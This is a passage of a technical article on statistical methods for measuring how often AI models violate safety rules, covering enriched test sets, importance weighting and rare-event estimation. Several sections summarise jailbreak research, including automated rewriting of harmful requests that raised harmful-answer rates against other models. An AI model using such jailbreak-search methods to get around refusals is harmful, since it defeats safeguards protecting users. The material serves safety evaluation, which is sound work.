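A classifier can pick out risky prompts from real traffic, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it selects 2% of traffic, including 80% of the risky prompts. Risky prompts then make up 40% of the set, and detecting update A takes about 80 prompts per version instead of 25. But the set will miss risky prompts that the classifier doesn't recognise.

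Developers can also automate the search. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers used existing attack programs to rewrite the requests, with four small open models as targets, and then selected 500 of the rewritten prompts. The most effective selection produced harmful answers 81.8% of the time on average across ten other models, compared with 18.4% for the original HarmBench requests. Such a search finds only the kinds of attack that its programs can produce and its judge classifies as successful.

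### Why failed prompts look better on a retest

Choosing prompts because the old version failed on them exaggerates its violation rate. Suppose testers give the old version 1,000 risky prompts, once each. It has a 50% chance of violating on each of 100 prompts and a 1-in-30 chance on each of the other 900, for an average of 8%. It will violate on about 80 prompts, 50 from the first group and 30 from the second, and the testers keep these 80 as their enriched set.

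The old version's recorded violation rate on this set is 100%, because the testers dropped every prompt on which it behaved well. If it answers the 80 prompts again, it will violate on only about 26 of them, or 33%. This drop is an example of *regression to the mean*. It occurs because the testers selected the prompts partly on the basis of violations that happened by chance, and many of those won't happen again.

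If the testers compare a new version with the original record, an update that changed nothing will seem to have eliminated two-thirds of the violations. Even a version twice as likely to violate on each prompt would have a violation rate of 65% and look like an improvement. No update could look worse than the old version, because the violation rate in the original record is 100%.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a large effect of this kind in SkillsBench, which tests whether coding agents do better with sets of instructions called skills. Each agent tried each task up to three times with the skill and up to three times without it. Zhang and Long used some of the attempts to select the cases in which the skill seemed to hurt. The average score on these cases was 56.2 percentage points lower with the skill in the attempts used for selection, but only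 9.9 points lower in attempts they had set aside. In 58% of all cases, every attempt without the skill failed, so the results couldn't have shown any harm from it.

The remedy is to discard the answers used for selection and have both versions answer the selected prompts again. In the example, the old version and an identical new version would then both score about 33%, and the version with doubled risks would score 65%.

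Testers can also reduce the effect of chance by trying each prompt several times before selecting it. Larsen found that a single try misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least ten tries when deciding whether to release a model.

### A set built from one version's weak points

Fresh answers remove the effect of luck, but the old version is still unusually likely to violate on the selected prompts. Suppose an update changes which prompts tend to cause violations. The new version has a 50% chance of violating on a different 100 of the 1,000 prompts and a 1-in-30 chance on the rest, so its average is still 8%. On the 80 selected prompts, it will violate about four times, or 5%, compared with 33% for the old version, so it will seem six times safer even though its average rate hasn't changed.

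Updates often make a model better on some prompts and worse on others. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. On an instruction-following test, the average score rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The pass rate rose reliably by at least 20 points on 11.3% of the prompts and fell by at least that much on 8.3%. A test set built from GPT-5.4's failures would tend to include the prompts that improved and leave out those that got worse.

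The same bias can affect published comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected given how it made the prompts. Astra may well be more robust, but this set exaggerates the difference if the prompts work best against the models they were written to break.

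In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to filter the easy questions out of four language tests. Scores generally fell, but a model scored especially low on a set it had been used to filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter.

Choosing prompts that work against several models may reduce this bias. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their set without any Llama models, its success rate against two other Llama models fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The result was similar for Gemma models.

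To keep prompt selection from biasing a comparison of two versions, testers can run both on the same candidate prompts, keep every prompt on which either one fails, and then collect new answers from both. Alternatively, they can select prompts by topic, without looking at either version's answers.

### Why fixed sets become less useful

A fixed set can miss failures that only newer models have. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had answered wrongly. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the selected questions. These scores imply that the selected set excludes about 50 of that model's roughly 750 errors. A set built from the failures of a single old version would probably miss more.

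Prompts can also leak into training. If developers train a new version on the failures in the set, it may learn to handle those prompts without becoming safer on similar ones. OpenAI tried to guard against this in its jailbreak test by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data. This doesn't correct for the choice of older models as targets.

Leakage can also happen when developers use test prompts to choose between candidate models. *ReSI* (2026), which describes a method for making models safer over repeated rounds, warns that some of the prompts used for selection also appear in its final tests, and therefore does not count those results as independent evidence.

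As models improve, they may pass nearly every prompt in a set, which is called *saturation*. Violations on the set then become rare again, so the set loses its advantage. In the system card for its ChatGPT agent, OpenAI introduced a harder set to measure further progress. By the time it released Astra, it had also dropped two saturated tests of resistance to malicious instructions. Xu and Wu looked for public tests with questions that at least one of their three models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. In several widely used tests, only 7% to 27% of the sampled questions met that criterion.

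Developers can deal with all three problems by renewing the set regularly. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt theirs without any of the original prompts, and the new set ranked ten models almost the same way, with only 4 of 45 pairs in the opposite order. Developers still have to test both versions of a model on the same edition, since giving the new version a harder one would make it look worse.

### Why the success rate is the wrong measure

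A test set's value, like that of Kaur's red-team campaigns, depends on its *discrimination*, meaning how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. Developers may be tempted to choose the prompts with the highest *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce a violation, but a high rate alone does not ensure discrimination.

The table shows how many answers testers would need from each version to distinguish an acceptable version from an unacceptable one with 80% power, calculated with the difference formula.

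| Violation rate of the acceptable version | Violation rate of the unacceptable version | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | about 40 |
| 8% | 40% | about 25 |
| 85% | 90% | about 680 |
| 90% | 90% | no number is enough |

The same test set can be good at detecting one kind of change and useless for detecting another. A clean answer to a risky prompt is 0.65 times as likely after update A as before it, which makes it as informative as about 107 clean answers to ordinary prompts. After update B, a clean answer to a risky prompt is as likely as before, so it provides no evidence.

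Zhang and colleagues measured both properties, counting two models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals for their violation rates did not overlap. For single-message attacks, choosing the prompts with the most successes gave the 81.8% success rate but separated only 32 of the 45 pairs of models. Choosing evenly across the 200 harmful requests lowered the success rate to 73.3% and separated 38 pairs. Choosing prompts at random lowered it further, to 53.1%, and separated 39. For attacks that run over several messages, however, the set with the highest success rate also separated the most pairs.

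Developers can also select prompts for their discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for six safety tests, using a method from exam design. In the model it uses, the probability of a safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's general level of safety, b is the difficulty of the prompt and a is its discrimination. The information that one answer gives about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). It is greatest when P is 50% and falls to almost nothing when a prompt nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

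This method gives each version a single safety level, so if one version is safer overall, the formula predicts that it will be safer on every prompt with a positive a. It can't represent updates like those Xu and Wu observed, which help on some prompts and hurt on others.

### What a change on an enriched set means

If both versions give fresh answers to a fairly chosen set, a significant rise in violations shows that the new version is worse on that mix of prompts. This is a good reason to investigate before release, but it doesn't show the violation rate in real use or how much that rate has changed. If the risky prompts caused only a fifth of the old version's violations and nothing else changed, a fivefold rise on the set would make the overall rate only 1.8 times the old one. To calculate the overall rate, developers need samples of every kind of prompt and need to know how common each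 kind is in real use. They can separately study whether changes on a particular set usually predict changes in real use by replaying real conversations.

A rise in the measured violation rate can also come from how responses are judged. On OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, the rate of hate violations rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text caused the rise, and such translations don't break its rules. Enriched sets may be especially prone to this problem because they contain many borderline cases. Phang and colleagues found that filtering out easy questions left a higher share of questions on which human labellers disagreed.

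Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. The mix of harmful requests, the definition of success and the way of counting all have to match. Suppose the old version has an 8% chance of a violation each time it is given a risky prompt. If testers try each prompt ten times and count it as failed when any try produces a violation, the old version's failure rate is 57%. If they then try each prompt only once with update A and its failure rate is 40%, update A looks safer, although it is five times as likely to violate on each try.

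An unchanged result on the enriched set doesn't rule out a rise elsewhere, so testers should also include ordinary prompts. With 3,000 prompts per version, they could use 50 risky prompts and 2,950 ordinary ones and analyse the two groups separately. Lowering the significance threshold to 2.5% for each group keeps the total false alarm rate within 5%. They would still have roughly 90% power to detect either update A or update B.

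## Weighting enriched samples back to the deployment rate

An enriched test set overstates the violation rate in real use because it contains a larger share of risky prompts than real traffic does. Developers can correct for this if they know how likely each prompt was to enter the sample. They multiply each violation by an *importance weight*, a factor that makes the sample represent real traffic.

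Suppose a developer has a log of a million interactions, 10,000 risky and 990,000 ordinary. The old version violates on 8% of the risky prompts and 0.02% of the ordinary ones, so rerunning the whole log would produce about 800 + 198 = 998 violations, or 1 per 1,000. The developer can collect only 4,000 answers, so they draw 2,000 prompts at random from each group. A risky prompt has a 1 in 5 chance of entering this sample, so each violation on a risky prompt counts as 5. An ordinary prompt has a 1 in 495 chance, so each violation on one counts as 495. On average, the sample will contain 160 violations on risky prompts and 0.4 on ordinary ones, which gives a weighted total of 160 × 5 + 0.4 × 495 = 998, the same as for the full log.

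### Dividing by the chance of selection

The general form of this calculation is the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, published in 1952. If the log has N prompts and prompt i has probability πᵢ of entering the sample, then

estimated violation rate = (1/N) × sum of 1/πᵢ over all violations in the sample.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many samples. A violation with a 1 in 495 chance of entering the sample counts as 495 when it does and as 0 when it doesn't, which averages to 1. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, suggest thinking of a weight as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents.

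The older *Hansen-Hurwitz estimator* is for sampling with replacement, where the same prompt can come up more than once. It divides each violation by the probability qᵢ of picking that prompt on a single draw, and then averages over the n draws:

estimated violation rate = (1/N) × (1/n) × sum of 1/qᵢ over all draws that produce a violation.

Penn State's statistics lesson *Unequal Probability Sampling* works through a small example in which both estimators are unbiased. They give nearly the same answer when the sample is a small part of the log.

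If sampling happens in several steps, the selection probabilities multiply. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the self-driving car company Waymo uses two steps to estimate how often new software would cause rare events such as traffic jams. Waymo first samples stretches of recorded driving and simulates them with the new software, then samples the suspicious simulations for human review. A chatbot developer could do the same with prompts and flagged answers. If an ordinary prompt has a 1 in 495 chance of selection and people then review 1 in 10 of the flagged answers, a confirmed violation from an ordinary prompt counts as 4,950 violations.

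Angell and colleagues apply the same kind of weighting to a model's answers instead of its prompts.

### How to divide 4,000 samples

When every prompt in a group has the same chance of selection, developers can simply measure the violation rate in each group and average the rates according to the groups' shares of real traffic. This is the *stratified estimator*:

estimated rate = sum over groups of W × p̂,

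variance = sum over groups of W² × p(1 − p) / n,

where W is the group's share of traffic, p its true violation rate, p̂ the measured one and n the number of prompts sampled from it. The table shows the resulting standard error for four ways of dividing 4,000 samples.

| Way of sampling | Risky prompts | Ordinary prompts | Standard error (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 40 | about 3,960 | 0.50 |
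| Even split | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.32 |
| Neyman allocation | 649 | 3,351 | 0.26 |
| In proportion to violations | 3,206 | 794 | 0.50 |

*Neyman allocation* minimizes the standard error for a fixed number of samples by making each group's n proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). Here it assigns only 16% of the samples to the risky group, although that group produces 80% of the violations. With this allocation, 4,000 samples are as informative as about 14,300 random ones.

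The ordinary group needs so many samples because it makes up 99% of traffic, so a small error in its measured rate has a large effect on the total. With the even split, this group accounts for 96% of the estimate's variance. A single violation among its 2,000 prompts raises the estimate by 0.5 per 1,000, as much as 99 violations in the risky group, and a sample of that size contains any violations only a third of the time.

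Liu (2019) derives the general rule in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. When violations are rare, the chance of selecting an item should be proportional to the square root of its risk. In the example, a risky prompt is 400 times as likely to cause a violation as an ordinary one, but the developer should sample it only about 19 times as often. Sampling it 400 times as often, as in the last row of the table, is no better than random sampling. At YouTube, weighted sampling more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

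The best allocation depends on the groups' violation rates, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The developer can first estimate these rates from a small pilot sample of each group, adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable answer to each group's results so that a group with no violations in the pilot still gets more samples.

### Comparing two versions

To compare two versions, developers subtract one weighted estimate from the other. If the two samples are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. For the enriched test set example, the table shows the standard error of the difference between the old version and each of the three updates, with 4,000 samples per version. Update A makes violations five times as common on both risky and ordinary prompts. Update B adds violations only on ordinary prompts. Update C halves violations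 on risky prompts but makes them ten times as common on ordinary ones.

| Update | True rise per 1,000 | Random sampling | Even split | Neyman allocation for the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| B | 4.0 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.14 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.81 |

For updates B and C, the even split is worse than random sampling because the additional violations occur on ordinary prompts, and the even split includes only about half as many ordinary prompts. By the normal approximation, which is rough with so few violations on ordinary prompts, a two-sided test would detect update B 90% of the time with random sampling, 77% with the even split and 93% with the Neyman allocation. A developer who doesn't know where an update will increase violations should therefore use mostly ordinary prompts in the sample.

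If both versions answer the same sampled prompts, developers can use a weighted form of McNemar's test. Each discordant prompt counts as +w if only the new version violates and −w if only the old one does, where w is the prompt's weight. The test statistic is the sum of these signed weights divided by √(Σw²). If the risky prompts show no change, a single violation on an ordinary prompt with a weight of 495 gives a value of about 1, well below the 1.96 required for a two-sided test. Chen and colleagues suggest that their confidence interval method could similarly handle differences between two rates by using positive and negative weights.

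### A poor classifier costs precision

Real prompts don't come labelled as risky or ordinary, so developers use a classifier to sort them. Even when the classifier makes mistakes, the estimate is correct on average. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) makes this point about how social media companies could report the share of rule-breaking posts that they catch. The classifier only determines how many items people examine from each group, and people then decide which of those items are violations. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

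Suppose a classifier puts 2% of traffic in the risky group and catches 80% of the truly risky prompts. The other 20% go into the ordinary group, where the developer still samples some of them. With the best allocation for these two groups, the standard error is 0.35 per 1,000, compared with 0.26 for a perfect classifier and 0.50 for random sampling. A bad classifier can produce a larger standard error than random sampling if the developer samples too heavily from the group it flags. If it picked 1% of traffic at random and the developer drew half the sample from each group, the standard error would be 0.70.

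Wei and colleagues tested the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities. They sorted comments into eight equal-sized groups by classifier score and labelled 50 from each as a pilot. They calculated that, depending on the community, their method would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to estimate the rate to within 20%. The classifier was useful even though it had been trained on data from a different community.

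Personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of these comments, making them much more common than the violations in the running example. Estimating a rate of 1 per 1,000 to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 96,000 random samples. Sampling from the example's two groups with the Neyman allocation would reduce this to about 27,000.

### When one violation decides the result

Suppose the old version answers the even split of 4,000 prompts twice and produces 160 risky violations each time. If the first run has no ordinary violations and the second has one, the estimated rate rises from 0.8 to 1.3 per 1,000, an increase of 62%, although the model hasn't changed. Two runs of the same version will differ in their number of ordinary violations almost half the time.

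Chen and colleagues report that Waymo's reviewers confirmed 38 events of one type, all with fairly small weights, which gave an estimated rate of 231 on a scale that Waymo adjusted for confidentiality. The reviewers also found one event of another type, with a large weight. Including it raised the combined estimate to 385 and the upper end of the 90% confidence interval from 472 to 2,060.

A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish approximated as

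(Σw)² / Σw².

For the even split, this gives 2,040 out of 4,000. The formula assumes that weights are unrelated to violations, so it underrates a well-designed enriched sample. The even split has the same standard error as about 9,800 random samples. The formula is more informative when applied to the violations alone. If the sample contains 160 risky violations and one ordinary one, these 161 violations are worth only 6.7 equally weighted ones.

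Even this check fails if the sample contains no ordinary violations, which happens 67% of the time. The 160 risky violations then have equal weights, so the check counts all 160 in full. The usual standard error formula also fails, because it treats the ordinary group's rate as exactly zero. The estimate is then 0.80 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.92, which excludes the true rate of 1.0. In a similar example with 1,000 samples, Liu found that the calculated standard error was 40% too small on average when the low-risk group had no violations.

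*Bootstrapping*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this problem because it can't produce a violation that the sample lacks. Chen and colleagues simulated one common version and found that, when confirmed events were very scarce, its 90% intervals could miss the true rate almost every time.

They propose an *exponential bootstrap* instead. It multiplies each observed weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, adds up the results and repeats this 10,000 times. To calculate the upper limit, it also adds one imaginary violation with a large weight, in case the sample narrowly missed one. In the running example, with 160 risky violations and no ordinary ones, an imaginary violation with a weight of 495 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 2.3 per 1,000. Applying the rule of three to the ordinary group and adding the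 risky group's 0.8 per 1,000 gives almost the same limit.

The exponential bootstrap also avoids an odd result of some older methods, whose lower limit can fall when testers find another violation. In Waymo's case, including the heavily weighted event lowered one such limit from 148 to 141, although the combined rate for two types of event can't be lower than the rate for one of them. With the exponential bootstrap, the limit rose from 149 to 226. The method is less reliable when the sampling focuses too heavily on high-risk items. In one such simulation, its 90% intervals missed the true rate more than 35% of the time.

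Facebook had a similar problem. On many days, its reviewers found no violations of policies that only 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 100,000 posts violate. For such policies, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, recommend reporting an upper limit on the violation rate. Their simpler method divides posts into five to ten groups by classifier score and adds a fraction of an imaginary violation to each group. In simulations based on a policy with 3 violations per 10,000 posts, the method's upper limits were reliable with 20,000 or more labels. Limits from bootstrapping were too low more often than intended, especially with fewer labels.

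### The case for and against truncating weights

A developer can limit the influence of a single violation by *truncating* the weights, which means lowering every weight above some maximum to that maximum. The estimate then varies less between samples but is too low on average.

If the developer truncates the weight of 495 to 100, the old version's estimated rate averages 0.84 per 1,000 instead of 1.0, and its standard error drops from 0.32 to 0.09. Truncation improves the estimate of the old version's rate, because the typical total error, which combines bias and random variation, falls from 0.32 to 0.18.

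Truncation is much riskier when comparing versions, because it plays down violations on ordinary prompts, where an update may have added some:

| Version | True rate per 1,000 | Average estimate with weights truncated at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Update A | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Update B | 5.0 | 1.64 |
| Update C | 2.4 | 0.80 |

With truncated weights, the fivefold rise from update B looks like a doubling, and update C seems to make the model slightly safer. The developer should therefore report truncated estimates only alongside the untruncated ones, and should choose the maximum weight before seeing the results.

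It is better to prevent large weights when designing the sample. Hesterberg (1995) describes how in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. The developer draws part of the sample at random from real traffic and the rest from the enriched distribution. If the random part makes up a share λ of the sample, no weight can exceed 1/λ times the average weight. With a fifth of the sample drawn at random, the maximum is five times the average. Liu recommends a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Mixing the two sources doesn't bias the estimate. Without such a precaution, importance sampling can have infinite variance, as Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*.

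### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to images and videos that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It draws a sample each day, has a language model label each item and weights the results back to all views. The probability of selecting an item is proportional to

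C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of times users saw the item that day and s is its risk score from a classifier. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the views and the score affect the selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε is a floor that gives every item some chance of selection, even if its score is close to zero. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

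The estimated share of views is

Σ(C × y / q) / Σ(C / q),

where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and q is the item's selection probability on each draw. To estimate the variance, Pinterest calculates C × (y − estimated share) / q for every sampled item and measures how much these values vary. It also uses bootstrapping to check for days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate.

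In three policy areas, violations were 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in samples selected using the risk scores as in samples selected by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. With γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1. A few extreme weights dominated every estimate, and the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels.

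Pinterest also simulated a classifier that becomes less accurate over time. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and by 63% with severe deterioration. The effective sample size hardly changed even as the interval widened, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations in the sample. When it updates the classifier, it calculates the rate once with the old scores and once with the new ones. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error.

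Large weights also magnify the labelling model's mistakes. In the running example, a labelling model with a 0.5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10 of the 2,000 ordinary prompts. Each mistake has a weight of 495, so together they would add about 5 per 1,000 to the estimate, as much as the new version's violation rate. People should therefore check every flag in the ordinary group, which is quick because there are few. Pinterest's experts re-examine the most influential violations before they accept an unusual rise as real. To estimate the labelling model's error rates, Pinterest has people label a random part of the same weighted sample, because errors may be more common on risky or popular items.

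With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. Dobi and colleagues consider their formula for the detectable change a best case. In many policy areas, labelling problems and changes in the mix of topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does.

### Errors that weighting cannot fix

Weighting can't account for prompts that had no chance of selection. If the developer samples only risky prompts, the weighted estimate for the old version is 0.8 per 1,000 instead of 1.0. Liu warns that a group can also be excluded by accident. If an earlier sample found no violations in a low-risk group, a formula based on past rates may assign no more samples to it, and the developer would then miss any rise in the group's violation rate.

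If people review only the cases a judge flags, the violations it misses have no chance of being selected. Chen and colleagues assume that their automatic filter catches every real event, and note that giving unflagged cases some chance of review would remove the need for this assumption.

Hand-written test prompts have no selection probability, because nobody drew them from real traffic. To weight them, a developer would have to estimate how common similar prompts are in real use. If a model version commits violations on 40% of the hand-written prompts, and similar prompts make up between 0.1% and 1% of traffic, those similar prompts would contribute between 0.4 and 4 violations per 1,000 interactions. That range is too wide to show whether the overall rate is acceptable. Even a precise estimate of the share of similar prompts in traffic would help only if the hand-written prompts were as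 likely to cause violations as the real ones. Reporting results on hand-written prompts separately is safer.

Missing labels can bias the estimate too. Suppose reviewers have finished all 2,000 risky prompts but only 1,000 of the ordinary ones. If the developer averages the weighted results of the 3,000 finished prompts, the old version's estimated rate is 1.2 per 1,000 instead of 1.0, because the finished prompts include too many risky ones. Calculating each group's rate from its own finished prompts avoids this bias, as long as violations don't take longer to review than other answers in the same group.

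The traffic shares can also be out of date. If risky prompts have grown from 1% to 2% of traffic, the old version's true rate is now 1.8 per 1,000, but the old shares still give 1.0. A developer who used the old shares for the old version and the new shares for the new one would see an 80% rise even if the two versions behaved identically.

Using the same shares for both versions prevents this false alarm, but the measured ratio can still be wrong if the shares are outdated. Update B appears to multiply the violation rate by 5 with the outdated shares, but by only 3.2 with the current ones, because risky prompts, which update B doesn't affect, now cause more of the old version's violations. Developers should recalculate both versions' rates with recent traffic shares. They can do this without collecting new answers if the prompts within each group have stayed much the same.

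## Estimating violation probabilities too small to sample directly

Weighting helps only if the sample contains some violations. Suppose a model violates a value once in a billion answers. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 violations, so direct sampling would need about 100 billion answers. Since 2024, researchers have developed estimators that need far fewer answers.

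Some of these methods estimate *random-input risk*, the probability that a randomly drawn input makes the model violate a value when the model always picks its most likely words. Others estimate prompt-level risk, where the prompt is fixed and only the model's choice of words varies. In real use, both the prompt and the model's choice of words vary.

### Rare triggers among random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied random-input risk in three small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. In place of a violation, Wu and Hilton used an event that a computer can check exactly, which is that the model's most likely next token is a particular target token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each type to get reference probabilities,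 and picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each estimator to 65,536 model runs, so direct sampling would usually not have produced the target token.

Two of Wu and Hilton's four estimators use importance sampling. They search for inputs that raise the target token's score, sample more of those inputs, and weight each one to correct for the oversampling. The simpler version adjusts each position in the input separately. The other changes one token at a time and takes the rest of the input into account. The simpler version did better on the smaller models, and the other did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens.

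The other two estimators run the model on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its next-token scores, and extrapolate from these, so they don't have to find an input that triggers the event. The better one, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

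Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The fourth estimator, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number every time. But importance sampling can fail when triggering inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

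### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a different approach on the same models and tokens. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened:

P(event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(event given the last step).

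Five steps with a probability of 10% each have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, and about a thousand samples are enough to estimate each step's probability reasonably well.

In their version, the samples are artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones. Each sample's score is the margin by which the target token beats its strongest competitor. At first, nearly all the scores are negative. The algorithm sets a threshold that some of the samples pass, discards the others, and copies the survivors to restore the original number. It then moves the copies at random to spread them out, without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It repeats these steps with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the shares that passed each threshold to estimate the probability.

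The best estimator depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalised errors. When they penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition performed best because its estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero.

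Wu and Hilton had used a penalty of the second kind, the Itakura-Saito loss:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each estimator's results using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu's own loss function avoids this step.

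An estimator that tends to overestimate probabilities may suit a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but it is less suitable for measuring a change. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimates the rarest events most, so if an update made a very rare event more common, the estimator would tend to underestimate the increase.

Splitting's errors varied more from token to token, its fitted distribution may not match the real one, and some of its artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. The reference probabilities are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Both studies are far from practical use because they cover only tiny models and single tokens, and recognising a violation usually takes a whole answer.

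### Prompts that fail once in thousands of tries

Angell and colleagues studied prompt-level risk using larger models and whole answers. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one answer generated by choosing the most likely word at each step, and 10,000 answers sampled at random. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

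| Model | Most likely answer only | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 or more, it responded harmfully to more.

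The AI judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer was acceptable. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so if the judge's false positive rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 2 in 100,000 on Olmo's answers. The rate could be different for other models' answers.

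### Reweighting answers from a less safe model

Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues sample from a *proposal model*, a variant of the tested model that violates more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x to a fixed prompt, q(x) the probability that the proposal model gives it, and h(x) a label that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The prompt-level risk is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) doesn't change it:

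risk = sum over all answers of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

This is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers from the proposal model. Testers can therefore sample k answers from the proposal model and calculate

estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the answers that violate.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's importance weight. Testers can compute it because a language model assigns a probability to every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every violation that the tested model can.

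Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with a refusal or with one of two harmful answers, A and B, and the total probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000.

| Answer | Tested model | Even proposal | Weight | Uneven proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 60% | not counted | 60% | not counted |
| Violation A | 0.008% | 32% | 0.00025 | 39.99% | 0.0002 |
| Violation B | 0.002% | 8% | 0.00025 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

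In 500 answers, the even proposal produces about 200 violations. Each has a weight of 0.00025, so the estimate is 200 × 0.00025 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true risk. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 3.3 million answers to be as precise, and 500 answers sampled directly would contain no violations 95% of the time.

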